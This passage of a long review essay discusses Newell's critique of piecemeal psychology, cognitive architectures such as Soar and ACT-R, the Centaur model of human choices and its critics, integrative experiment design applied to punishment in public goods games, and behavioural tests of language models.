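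Gobet (2017), in *Allen Newell's program of research*, assessed a journal issue of such studies against Newell's demands, and most did badly. Half of the papers closely examined the players' strategies, but several still averaged over them. Only two used computational models, and no model could both play the game and account for human data. Nobody had studied one game systematically or modelled several tasks at once. Gobet concluded that the papers used sophisticated methods but contributed little to Newell's programme, and that they were typical of psychology in this respect. The papers show that choosing a complex task isn't enough, since researchers can ask small, unconnected questions about *League of Legends* as easily as about lists of digits.

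More recent work on games comes closer to meeting the demands. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes the Intuitive Gamer, a model of people who are new to a game and are deciding whether it is worth playing. Models of experts search many moves ahead, which a beginner is unlikely to do. The Intuitive Gamer does a much smaller search of the same kind, so it can play the games, and its makers can compare it with novices.

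### Can an architecture be wrong?

The psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice made the most thorough early criticism of Newell's project. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), they argued that Newell had not dealt with the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, that Soar was poorly specified as a theory, and that it did not hold up well when they tested it closely. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program won't run until the programmer has settled every detail, including many the theory doesn't cover, and readers may not be able to tell which details are meant as claims about the mind.

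In the rules for adding, for example, Rule 2 uses a single cycle to add one to the count and subtract one from the steps left. A programmer could instead write two rules, one for each change. The answers would be the same, but 3 + 6 would take eight cycles instead of five. With a 50-millisecond cycle, each extra count would add 100 milliseconds instead of 50. Unless the architecture gives some reason to prefer one version, a modeller can look at the data and then choose the version that fits.

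A related complaint is that an architecture able to model anything rules nothing out. Newell deliberately included some of this flexibility. His first criterion was that a theory must allow people to behave in almost any way the situation calls for, because people can learn air-traffic control or computer programming. An architecture that meets this criterion can't rule out many answers to a task, but it can still restrict how people reach them. If every rule takes 50 milliseconds and only one can act at a time, nobody can apply ten rules in less than half a second. Experiments can refute claims like this, unless modellers respond by deciding that the person used fewer rules.

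Newell defended his approach by citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists usually work within research programmes rather than testing single theories and abandoning them when they fail. A research programme has a core of central ideas and surrounding assumptions that scientists are willing to change. It is progressing if the changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. On this view, a wrong prediction is no reason to give up Soar. Similarly, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune.

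This defence sets a standard that an architecture can fail. Cooper later examined the histories of Soar and ACT-R to see whether they had met it. He concluded in 2006 that both had developed broadly as Lakatos described, but that some changes to each did not count as progress by Lakatos's criteria, and that this happened more often with Soar than with ACT-R.

Gobet and Lane suggest a way to stop modellers from repairing one result at the expense of another. For each important experiment, they would store the human results, the stimuli, the procedure, and the method of comparing people with the model, all in a form that a computer can run. The computer would repeat all the tests whenever somebody changed the architecture. If a change improved the simulation of chess players but spoiled an earlier simulation of language learning, the problem would show up immediately. Results would then accumulate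 as Newell thought they did in artificial intelligence.

Even so, Gobet and Lane thought psychology had changed little in nearly 45 years. Most theories still covered one kind of experiment, and most were verbal. The architectures had simulated a limited number of phenomena, and experimental psychologists had paid little attention to them. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to set out a "standard model of the mind" that would collect what the leading architectures agreed on. Gobet and Lane welcomed the comparison but doubted that a standard model was near, noting that even the word "chunk" means different things in Soar, ACT-R and CHREST.

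### One language model for 160 experiments

Centaur can model many tasks without a new program for each. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained to predict text. They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed each experiment into words. Each transcript gives the instructions, followed by what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened on each trial. Binz and colleagues then trained the model further on these transcripts, counting only its errors in predicting the participants' responses. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the number already in Llama, and left the existing ones unchanged.

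Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held back. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual choice, averaged over choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of cognitive models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they compared the two. Each cognitive model had been built for one kind of task, and none was an architecture like ACT-R.

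Centaur also did well on experiments it had not been trained on. Its training data included a task in which people choose spaceships to fly to planets in search of treasure. When another experiment replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and a cognitive model 0.61 (lower scores are better). On a gambling task with three options, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98, although the closest tasks in Centaur's training data had only two options. Centaur also beat Llama on logic problems, even though Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

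Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the spaceship and magic-carpet kind of task better than Llama's did, though its training included no brain data. When people read sentences, its advantage was tiny.

### What was Centaur using?

People tend to repeat themselves, alternate, or follow other habits when they make a long series of choices. A model that learned these habits could predict many choices without using any information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task. When they removed the record of past choices, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models on some other tasks.

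Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried something similar on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, and press one key to plant a tree or another to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". In both cases, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they left only the letters of the keys people had pressed, Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models on two of the four.

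Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false instruction is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows a participant who often presses the other key. A careful reader would notice that the participant was not obeying the instruction and would ignore it too. The success with letters alone is better evidence of a shortcut, though it also counts against any cognitive model that predicts less accurately than a record of habits. Centaur did significantly worse in every other condition than with the full transcript, so it was using more than habits.

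*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows how much this varies between tasks. It reports Centaur's scores as more and more of the transcript disappears. Here they are as the typical probability Centaur gave to the participant's choice, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Full transcript | No instructions | Stimuli and feedback also hidden | Past choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
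| Gardening | 61% | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| Choosing by several ratings | 94% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Choosing between gambles | 65% | 64% | 59% | 57% |
| Columbia card task | 81% | 79% | 76% | 75% |

Removing the instructions makes hardly any difference, perhaps because the trials make the task fairly obvious. In the first two tasks, Centaur falls to chance without the stimuli and feedback. In the Columbia card task, where people decide whether to keep turning over cards, it predicts almost as well from past choices alone. The criticism that Centaur ignores the task is therefore about right for the card task but wrong for gardening. The low scores may exaggerate how much Centaur depends on the stimuli, because a transcript full of gaps is unlike anything in its training.

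Testing Centaur on new participants could not have revealed these shortcuts, since new participants have much the same habits as old ones. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test, in which Centaur had to generate behaviour itself. Suppose someone chooses the better of two slot machines for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the other for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will get 98 of the 99 predictions after the first trial right, but it will never switch machines when it has to play by itself.

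Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur had some of this weakness. In their version, the better machine changed after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted more weakly and in some runs never switched. They also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training, in which players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

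Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind, with better results. In a gambling task that measures exploration, Centaur earned about as much as people did, an average of 54.1 points compared with 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how choices changed from trial to trial. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this difference. A model can match people's average earnings without choosing as they do, so the two sets of results may be partly compatible, but they still conflict on whether Centaur explores like a person.

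The Centaur team has said little in public about the criticism. They did not respond to Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* When Centaur came out, Binz said that other researchers needed to validate it and that it was probably the worst version there would ever be (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the wider project, but had shifted the burden of proof.

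### Does predicting people explain them?

Even if a later version passed all these tests, some critics would still deny that it explained anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same approach could fit almost any data with some regularity in it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour in economic games much better than an artificial agent's (64% versus 35%). But this result shows what Centaur learned from human data, not that a language model trained on the artificial agent's choices would have failed to predict them. The old complaint about architectures that rule out no behaviour therefore applies more strongly to Centaur.

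*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) questions whether Centaur does many tasks at all, since in every experiment it reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. In a memory experiment, for example, a person may fail to repeat a string of digits because human memory capacity is limited. Centaur has the digits in its input throughout and has to predict when a person will forget them, which it can do well without having a similar limit. Newell wanted one program that carried out the tasks under the same limits as people, so that its errors would have the same causes as theirs.

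Training on transcripts also leaves out whatever can't be put into words. A verbal description of Shepard and Metzler's drawings, for example, probably couldn't preserve what made people take longer to compare them when the angle between them was larger.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that similar outputs are not enough to show that Centaur resembles a human mind. It also rejects the suggestion that Centaur's network is enough like a brain to make up for this. Better predictions of brain scans aren't enough either. Researchers already rank computer-vision networks by how well their internal activity predicts the activity of brains looking at the same pictures. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics object that a network can score well for the wrong reasons. In ordinary photographs an animal's shape and the texture of its coat go together, so a network that relies on texture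 may predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. A high score is weak evidence of which one the brain uses until researchers separate the two, for instance with a picture of a cat that has an elephant's skin.

Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory, and they give an example of how prediction might help. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, approved of each. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis from the data, which was that people choose the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then turned this into a formal model. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than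 Centaur's 72.5.

They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the new model didn't. In one, the most reliable expert approved only of product A, the next two approved only of product B, and the least reliable approved of both. B had three approvals to A's two, but the participant chose A. People evidently gave the best expert some weight even when there was no tie. When Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and the revised model was simple enough to understand.

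Here Centaur worked as a measuring instrument. Its score showed that people's choices could be predicted better than existing theories had predicted them, and its successes showed researchers where to look for an explanation. The explanation itself came from the simple model they built afterwards. An instrument can be useful in this way even if nobody knows how it works.

The simple model still leaves Newell's first question open. A weighted average will fit if each person weighs both considerations every time. It may also fit if people count approvals on some trials and follow the best expert on others, but then the average would describe a method that nobody used. Centaur's score can't distinguish these cases, since it measures only how predictable the choices are. To find out, researchers could ask the participants how they chose, as Siegler asked the children, and check their answers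 against how long they took.

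## Can experiments be designed so that their results combine?

To train Centaur, Binz and colleagues had to collect 160 experiments that psychologists had designed for separate purposes. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) proposed instead designing experiments to fit together from the start. They thought Newell's complaint still held after fifty years, and they blamed what they called the one-at-a-time approach. In this approach, each experiment tests one or a few hypotheses by varying one or a few factors and holding the rest fixed.

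### Why conflicting results stay in conflict

Their main example is whether people do better in groups. Researchers compare a group that works together with the same number of people working alone, and call it synergy if the group does better. After a century of experiments, some researchers report synergy and credit it to groups dividing up the work, passing on good solutions or catching mistakes. Others report that groups do worse because their members slack off, quarrel or go along with a bad idea. Psychologists have dozens of hypotheses about this, possibly hundreds, but they have no way to say how similar any two of the experiments are.

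Suppose one laboratory finds that groups of four beat individuals at solving puzzles, and another finds that groups of nine do worse than individuals at making estimates. The experiments differ in group size and task, and probably also in pay, time limits and whether the members know each other. Both results may be right for their own conditions, the laboratories' theories may disagree about the same conditions, or one of the results may be wrong. Nobody can tell which from the two papers, because each laboratory carefully reported the factor its theory was about and chose the others for convenience. This is what Almaatouq and colleagues mean by calling such experiments incommensurable.

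Researchers who work this way assume that factors their theory doesn't mention don't matter. That assumption is often safe in physics but much riskier in the study of people, where, as Meehl complained, almost everything is related to almost everything else.

The usual remedies for unreliable research don't solve the problem of combining results from different experiments. A larger sample measures the effect more precisely, but only under the conditions of that experiment. A successful replication confirms the result under those same conditions, and a failed one may mean either that the original was wrong or that the second laboratory changed something important without noticing. Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can allow for differences between them only if somebody recorded those differences in comparable terms. In 2022 one team pooled over 400 studies of "nudges",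 small changes in how people are offered a choice. Critics replied that unpublished failures were missing, that some of the studies were poor, and that the studies were too varied to average. Registering studies and analysis plans in advance can help with the first two problems, but not the third.

The choice of design can matter a great deal, as a case described by Wilson Cyrus-Lai, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann shows. In an earlier study, women who showed anger at work lost status. The participants, all from Connecticut, watched a single set of videos with one woman and one man. A collaboration then tested the idea with 27 designs at 68 sites in 23 countries. Overall, anger had much the same effect on the status of men and women. Six of the designs showed a bias in favour of men and one showed a bias in favour of women, but the results varied little from country to country. A team that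 picked one of those seven designs would have got a misleading answer, and repeating the experiment in more countries would not have corrected it.

Almaatouq and colleagues admit that their verdict on the wider literature comes from their own reading, which doesn't prove that piecemeal results never combine. Like Newell, they didn't count cases. They name two exceptions, research on auctions and on matching markets, where they think theory and experiment have built a consistent and useful body of knowledge.

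### Building a design space and searching it

Their alternative, integrative experiment design, begins with a list of every way experiments on a question might differ. Each item on the list is a dimension of the design space, and each possible experiment is a point in that space. For group performance, the dimensions would describe the task (such as whether people can divide it up), the members (such as their average skill), and how they work together (such as who can talk to whom). Almaatouq and colleagues think there might be more than 50 dimensions. Researchers can also place old experiments in the space to see on which dimensions any two differ.

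The number of possible experiments grows very quickly as features are added. Eight features with two possible values each give 256 experiments, which a consortium of laboratories could run, but fifty such features give over a quadrillion.

Researchers therefore have to run a sample and fit a model that predicts the rest. This is feasible only if the results follow some pattern. Suppose, for example, that 20 two-valued features affect the outcome separately and in pairs, but never in larger combinations. The model needs one number for the baseline, 20 for the separate effects and 190 for the pairs. Researchers could estimate these 211 numbers from a few hundred well-chosen experiments, if the measurements were precise enough, and then use the model to predict the results of all 1,048,576 experiments. If the outcome depended on every combination in its own way, they could not use a sample to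 predict the results of experiments they hadn't run.

The researchers then test the model's predictions in new experiments and revise the model, and if necessary the design space. Two experiments with the same coordinates but different results suggest that a dimension is missing. The researchers can drop a dimension that never affects the results. If the predictions keep failing, they may have chosen the wrong dimensions or reached a limit on what anyone can predict. Almaatouq and colleagues would consider it useful to discover such a limit.

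The simplest ways to choose the sample are to pick points at random or to spread them evenly. Neither depends on a particular theory, so the data remain useful when theories change. But in a large space, most of the experiments may be uninformative. Active learning tries to avoid this by using the model to choose the next experiment. Suppose that group size is the only dimension, and researchers have tested groups of 2, 4 and 20. Within that range, a model whose predictions become less certain with distance from the data will be least certain at 12, so a rule that picks the point of greatest uncertainty will choose 12 next. The researchers add the result, refit the model and use the rule again.

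Another rule might choose the point with the largest predicted effect. This works well for finding the best group size but teaches us little about the other sizes. Rianne Haartsen, Anna Gui and Emily Jones describe a method that combines the two aims in a session with one person. A computer first tries stimuli from all over the design space, then concentrates on those that produce the strongest brain response in that person.

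A drawback of active learning is that the sample depends on the model. If the model wrongly gives a dimension little weight early on, the search may skip the experiments that would have revealed the mistake.

### Gambles and hidden cues

When Almaatouq and colleagues wrote their article, nobody had carried out the whole procedure. They described some studies that had done part of it, including one by Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) on how people choose between gambles.

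The leading account of such choices is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people give losses more weight than equal gains and exaggerate small probabilities. In a simplified version, a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size. Someone offered a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 then values it at

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × λ × 100.

If λ is 2, the value is −45 and the person refuses. If λ is 1, losses and gains count equally, so the value is 5 and the person accepts.

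Earlier researchers had used an algorithm to pick more than 100 pairs of gambles from a 12-dimensional space. Peterson and colleagues collected choices for over 10,000 pairs. They found both of the effects that Kahneman and Tversky had described, but the strength of each effect varied across the space. A model in which these strengths changed smoothly predicted choices better than prospect theory did. In the simplified version, this means the value of λ depends on the gamble, including how much the possible outcomes vary and whether all of them are losses. Psychologists who treat loss aversion as a yes-or-no question can therefore get different answers by using different gambles.

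The other study concerned subliminal priming, in which something people don't consciously notice affects what they do. In 2015 Heiko Reuss and two colleagues asked people to pick out a target quickly after a cue telling them to favour either speed or accuracy. People followed the cue even when a second image, shown just before or after it, masked it so that they didn't notice it. Beth Baribault and colleagues (2018) tested this finding by randomly varying 16 features of the experiment, including details that nobody had expected to matter. They ran nearly 5,000 very small experiments and found that the masked cues affected people only under conditions that let them consciously see the cues. Even a very large replication of the original experiment would have tested only one combination of those features.

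### When does punishment help a group?

The fullest trial of the method so far is *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, by Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), published in *Science* in April 2026. In a public goods game, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player does better by letting the others do it. For example, four players might each have 20 coins and a shared fund that doubles whatever they put in and divides the result equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 40 coins. If one player keeps 20 coins while the others contribute all of theirs, the fund pays everyone 30, so the player who contributed nothing ends up with 50.

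Some versions let players punish others by spending coins to destroy some of theirs. Experiments around 2000 showed that this makes people contribute more, but later ones found that it can still leave the group poorer. In the example, raising contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' coins adds 5.6 coins to the group's total earnings. If it costs one coin to destroy three, the group loses four each time, so two punishments cost more than the extra contributions bring in. According to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), over 2,500 papers have studied punishment in these games without settling when it helps.

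Alsobay and colleagues described the games by 14 parameters. One was whether players could punish one another, and they ran the games in pairs that differed only in that. The groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for 1 to 30 rounds. In some games players could chat, see one another's earnings or reward one another, and in some they had to contribute all of their coins or none. The coins started either in each player's own account, so that players had to opt in to contributing, or in the common fund, so that they had to opt out.

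In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues spread 320 conditions, or 160 pairs, evenly over the design space and ran each condition once. In the second, they chose 20 new pairs at random and ran each condition 8 to 12 times. They did not use active learning. In total, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' coins in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. Its effect on earnings was much less consistent. In this table, 0 is what a group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything:

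| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | −11% |
| First wave, largest loss | 0.78 | 0.44 | −44% |
| First wave, largest gain | 0.56 | 0.80 | +43% |
| Second wave, average | 0.72 | 0.68 | −5.5% |
| Second wave, largest loss | 0.72 | 0.40 | −44% |
| Second wave, largest gain | 0.63 | 0.81 | +29% |

The abstract of *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, which Rand (2026) circulated on publication, says the effect on welfare ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. The 43% figure is less reliable because it comes from the first wave, where each game ran only once and Alsobay and colleagues had to group similar games into 20 clusters to estimate the uncertainty. In the more precise second wave, the largest gain was 29%. Even these figures are probably exaggerated, because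 the highest and lowest of twenty noisy estimates tend to be extreme partly by chance. By the study's own measure, real differences between settings account for only about a third of the variation in the estimates (34% in the first wave and 37% in the second). Still, the two waves together give good evidence that the effect of punishment depends on the setting.

### The forecasting contest

If the differences between settings follow a pattern, a model that has learned it should predict the results of new experiments. Alsobay and colleagues fitted several models to the first wave. They then had each model predict the earnings with punishment in the 20 new pairs, given each pair's parameters and its earnings without punishment. They gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games.

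They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors of the baseline),

where the baseline always predicts the average from the first wave. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the baseline scores 0. The best model scored 0.53. The average forecast of the academics scored 0.02 and that of the public 0.05. None of the 553 people beat the model individually.

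So the academics, as a group, did about as well as someone who gave the same answer every time. But most of them were not specialists in these games, and the model had learned from 160 comparisons run with the same software on similar participants, an advantage that general expertise doesn't provide. There were also only 20 experiments to predict, and although the model's typical error was about 30% smaller than either group's, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the academics just includes zero. Contestants predicted how much groups earn with punishment, which is partly predictable from how much they earn without it, so predicting the change would have been a harder test.

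Alsobay and colleagues also used the model to compare the parameters. They shuffled the values of one parameter at a time among the new experiments and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling whether players could chat increased the error by 60%. The next most important parameter was whether players had to opt in or opt out (18%), followed by several others, including the length of the game (11.5%). The power of a punishment relative to its price made almost no difference, although researchers had studied it a great deal. Alsobay and colleagues warn that a flaw in the model may explain this result.

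Many parameters mattered only in combination, as in the earlier case of worked examples and training. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. Having to opt out made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, but less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing.

### Who decides what goes into the space?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Almaatouq and colleagues' article with commentaries from other researchers, many of whom found its account of the problem more convincing than its solution. Mario Gollwitzer and Johannes Prager argued that researchers can't define the design space before they have theories, because many of its dimensions are themselves theoretical concepts. Counting a group's members takes no theory, but a researcher needs one to define and measure the group's "social perceptiveness." Each way of measuring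 it involves further choices, so the list of dimensions may never end.

Wendy Higgins and colleagues added that psychologists disagree about what the usual test of social perceptiveness measures, and that the more than 280 measures of depression seem to measure different things. Two experiments could therefore share a coordinate called "depression" but study different conditions. Pietro Amerio, Nicolas Coucke and Axel Cleeremans gave an example from research on consciousness, where an algorithm could identify which theory an experiment was testing from its methods alone.

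Almaatouq and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and replied that the first version of a design space doesn't have to be right, since experiments will show which dimensions are missing and which are useless. This is a good answer for features that vary between experiments, but it doesn't work for a feature that is the same in all of them, because that feature can't make their results differ. Alsobay and colleagues, for example, recruited all their participants from two online platforms. They point out that punishment works differently in different populations, and that their model would probably predict less well if they had included more populations.

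Marina Dubova and colleagues worried about the same thing on a larger scale. Early vision researchers used artificial patterns, and they could have mapped people's responses to them in great detail. But theories of vision changed quickly after other researchers tried natural images, which were outside the space of artificial patterns. Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues suspected that researchers would also leave out dimensions that might count against their own theories, and suggested that rivals build the space together.

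Several commentators thought psychology's main problem was a lack of theories. Moshe Hoffman, Tadeg Quillien and Bethany Burum argued that a theory should describe a causal process, because the process determines where the effect will occur. For example, if groups do well because their members can divide the work, they should do better on tasks that are easy to divide, and a researcher who knows this will not be surprised when they do badly on other tasks. On this view, much of the conflict in the literature comes from sweeping conclusions like "groups are synergistic", and researchers could avoid it by claiming only what their proposed process supports.

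That would help, but it leaves open what happens when several processes operate at once. Groups may divide the work efficiently and also slack off, and neither theory determines which effect will be larger. Almaatouq and colleagues think theories in the social sciences are seldom precise enough to settle such questions. The forecasting contest gives this view some support, since people who knew that chat and the length of the game were likely to matter still couldn't work out how all the factors would combine. But nobody entered a precise causal theory, so the contest isn't evidence that such a theory would have lost.

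Gijs Holleman and colleagues preferred a solution the psychologist Egon Brunswik had proposed about seventy years earlier. Brunswik wanted researchers to decide which situations they hoped to draw conclusions about and then take a representative sample of them, as pollsters do with voters. A design space, by contrast, may contain many situations that rarely or never occur.

This is a serious objection to averages over a design space. Suppose that punishment raises a group's earnings by 20 points when people can talk and lowers them by 20 when they can't. If half of the experiments allow talking, the average effect is zero, but if people can talk in 80% of such situations in the world, the average effect there is a gain of 12 points. So we can learn little about punishment in general from the finding that it reduced earnings by 11% on average. The objection has less force against the model,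 because anyone who knows how common each situation is can calculate the right average from the model's separate predictions. Almaatouq and colleagues also recommend looking at the part of the space that resembles the conditions a practitioner cares about. Almaatouq told MIT Sloan that these games differ greatly from real settings such as vaccination, and that policymakers should run an integrative experiment in their own setting.

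Gollwitzer and Prager also defended decisive experiments of the kind Platt admired. They would vary the few factors that best distinguish between theories, instead of spending money on random combinations. Jonathan Baron thought ordinary controlled experiments were the way to find out whether a cause exists and how it works, and that people who apply the results can work out the details by trial and error. Almaatouq and colleagues don't want to abolish such experiments. They cite a study that found employers were less likely to interview applicants with typically Black names, an important result even though the study didn't map the conditions under which this happens. They also accept that researchers may need one-at-a-time experiments to discover the dimensions of a new topic.

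### Is it cheaper?

Almaatouq and colleagues expected readers to object to the cost, so they made a rough estimate. They assumed that a typical paper costs $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection. On those assumptions, a research programme that tests about 100 points in a design space over several decades spends $100,000 on data and, by their reckoning, tens of millions of dollars in total. An integrative experiment that collects ten times as much data would spend $1 million on data. If it also needs ten times the labour of a typical paper, it would spend another $1 million on labour, for a total of $2 million. They concluded that integrative experiments are at least ten times better value.

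Their numbers support a smaller advantage. Spending $100,000 on data at $1,000 a paper implies 100 papers, which would cost $10.1 million in total, or about five times as much as the integrative experiment. The ratio reaches ten only if the programme takes about 200 papers. The saving also depends heavily on the guess about labour. If the integrative experiment needed as much work as 50 papers, it would cost $6 million, about 40% less than the 100 papers.

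The comparison also leaves out the earlier research needed to define the design space. Alsobay and colleagues could list parameters because other people had spent more than twenty years discovering what affects punishment. An integrative experiment can't replace that research, so it is fairer to compare its cost with that of the next 100 papers on a topic than with the first 100. It may still be good value by that measure, especially as later teams can reuse the software. Sakshi Ghai and Sanchayan Banerjee doubt that researchers in poorer countries would share equally in the benefits. Almaatouq and colleagues hope that they will, if funders require the big projects to share their tools.

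### A map or a mechanism?

The model that won the forecasting contest is an equation with weights for the parameters and for pairs of them. No term in it represents a player's anger, fear of revenge or decision to stop contributing. It is more like Cummins's tide tables than Newton's explanation of the tides. Berna Devezer made this point about integrative design in general, arguing that a theory has to explain an effect, not just list the conditions under which it occurs. Almaatouq and colleagues do allow researchers to use a model of the mechanism instead of a statistical one, but their method doesn't supply that model.

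Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games with chat helped punishment less when players could see one another's earnings, but they acknowledge that their results don't show why. Perhaps players lose the will to punish when they see that those who don't contribute or don't punish are earning more. Or perhaps players can work out who punished them and take revenge, which makes everyone more reluctant to punish. These explanations could be tested by varying another parameter in the design space, whether the game reveals who punished whom. If fear of revenge is the reason, seeing earnings should do more harm when players can also identify their punishers. An experimenter could check this with an ordinary controlled experiment at a well-chosen point in the design space, running many games that differ only in those two parameters.

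A map can also count against a proposed mechanism, as it did with subliminal priming. If people process the cue unconsciously, it should still affect them when they can't see it, but Baribault and colleagues found that it didn't. This conclusion depends on how researchers decide what a person has seen. Some rely on what people report and others on whether they can guess the cue correctly, and these measures can disagree.

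Integrative design therefore addresses one of Newell's complaints well, that results from different experiments have too little to do with one another. It does much less about his other complaint, that experimenters don't know which methods their subjects use to do the task. An experiment's coordinates record the conditions the experimenter set, but two people under identical conditions may use different methods, and the experimenter can't set the method the way they set the number of rounds.

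Stefan Glasauer raised a similar problem in another commentary. When people try to reproduce a series of time intervals, they tend to make short ones too long and long ones too short. On a scale where 0 means perfect accuracy and 1 means ignoring the interval completely, people in one experiment ranged from 0.1 to about 0.7 and averaged 0.44. When the intervals changed gradually from trial to trial rather than randomly, the average fell to 0.11. A map of averages would show that the order of the intervals matters. Glasauer and Zhuanghua Shi instead built a model in which each person has their own belief about how one interval relates to the next. They fitted it to each person's responses to the random series, and it predicted the drop to 0.11 without further adjustment. Because the differences between people had helped reveal the process, Glasauer suggested that researchers exploring a design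 space should pay special attention to the points where people differ most.

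## Do behavioural tests of language models repeat the problem?

A large language model is a neural network. Its developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. Nobody writes the methods it uses to translate or do sums. Training produces them by adjusting billions of numbers, and it is hard to work out the methods from those numbers. Researchers therefore often do what psychologists do. They set the model a task in words, called a prompt, and study the answer. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, add that this works on models of any size, whereas studying a model's internals is harder in larger models.

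### Familiar oppositions

Some questions researchers ask about language models would fit on Newell's list of oppositions. The papers cited in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) include "Do large language models have a theory of mind?" and one whose title begins "Clever Hans or neural theory of mind?" Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's movements. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it.

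*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original test but not all reworded versions. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to tests of this kind, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that a person could see what was in it. The models of the time often failed. They may have been unable to keep track of beliefs, but later researchers attributed many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not work out that people can see into them. The test of one ability therefore depended on an assumption about another, which is Duhem's problem again.

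*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most authors have reached sceptical conclusions about theory of mind in language models. But some now think that theory of mind takes several forms, and that a model might show these differently from a person. If so, the question of whether a model has theory of mind has no single answer.

Another opposition is between reasoning and memorising. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4, which could program a small 3D game. The next year, McCoy and colleagues showed that some of these abilities were less general than they looked. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model did far better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, than with other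 shifts. A general method should work about equally well for every shift, so this is good evidence that the model relied on familiar examples.

This evidence covers one task and an old model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that a large number of OpenAI's agents, working together, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. Memorisation alone can't explain that. But a model that reasons about one problem may still remember the answer to another, as children do with sums.

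### Sudden or gradual?

The third opposition on Newell's list was "continuous versus all-or-none learning". Researchers have argued over a similar question about language models since Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

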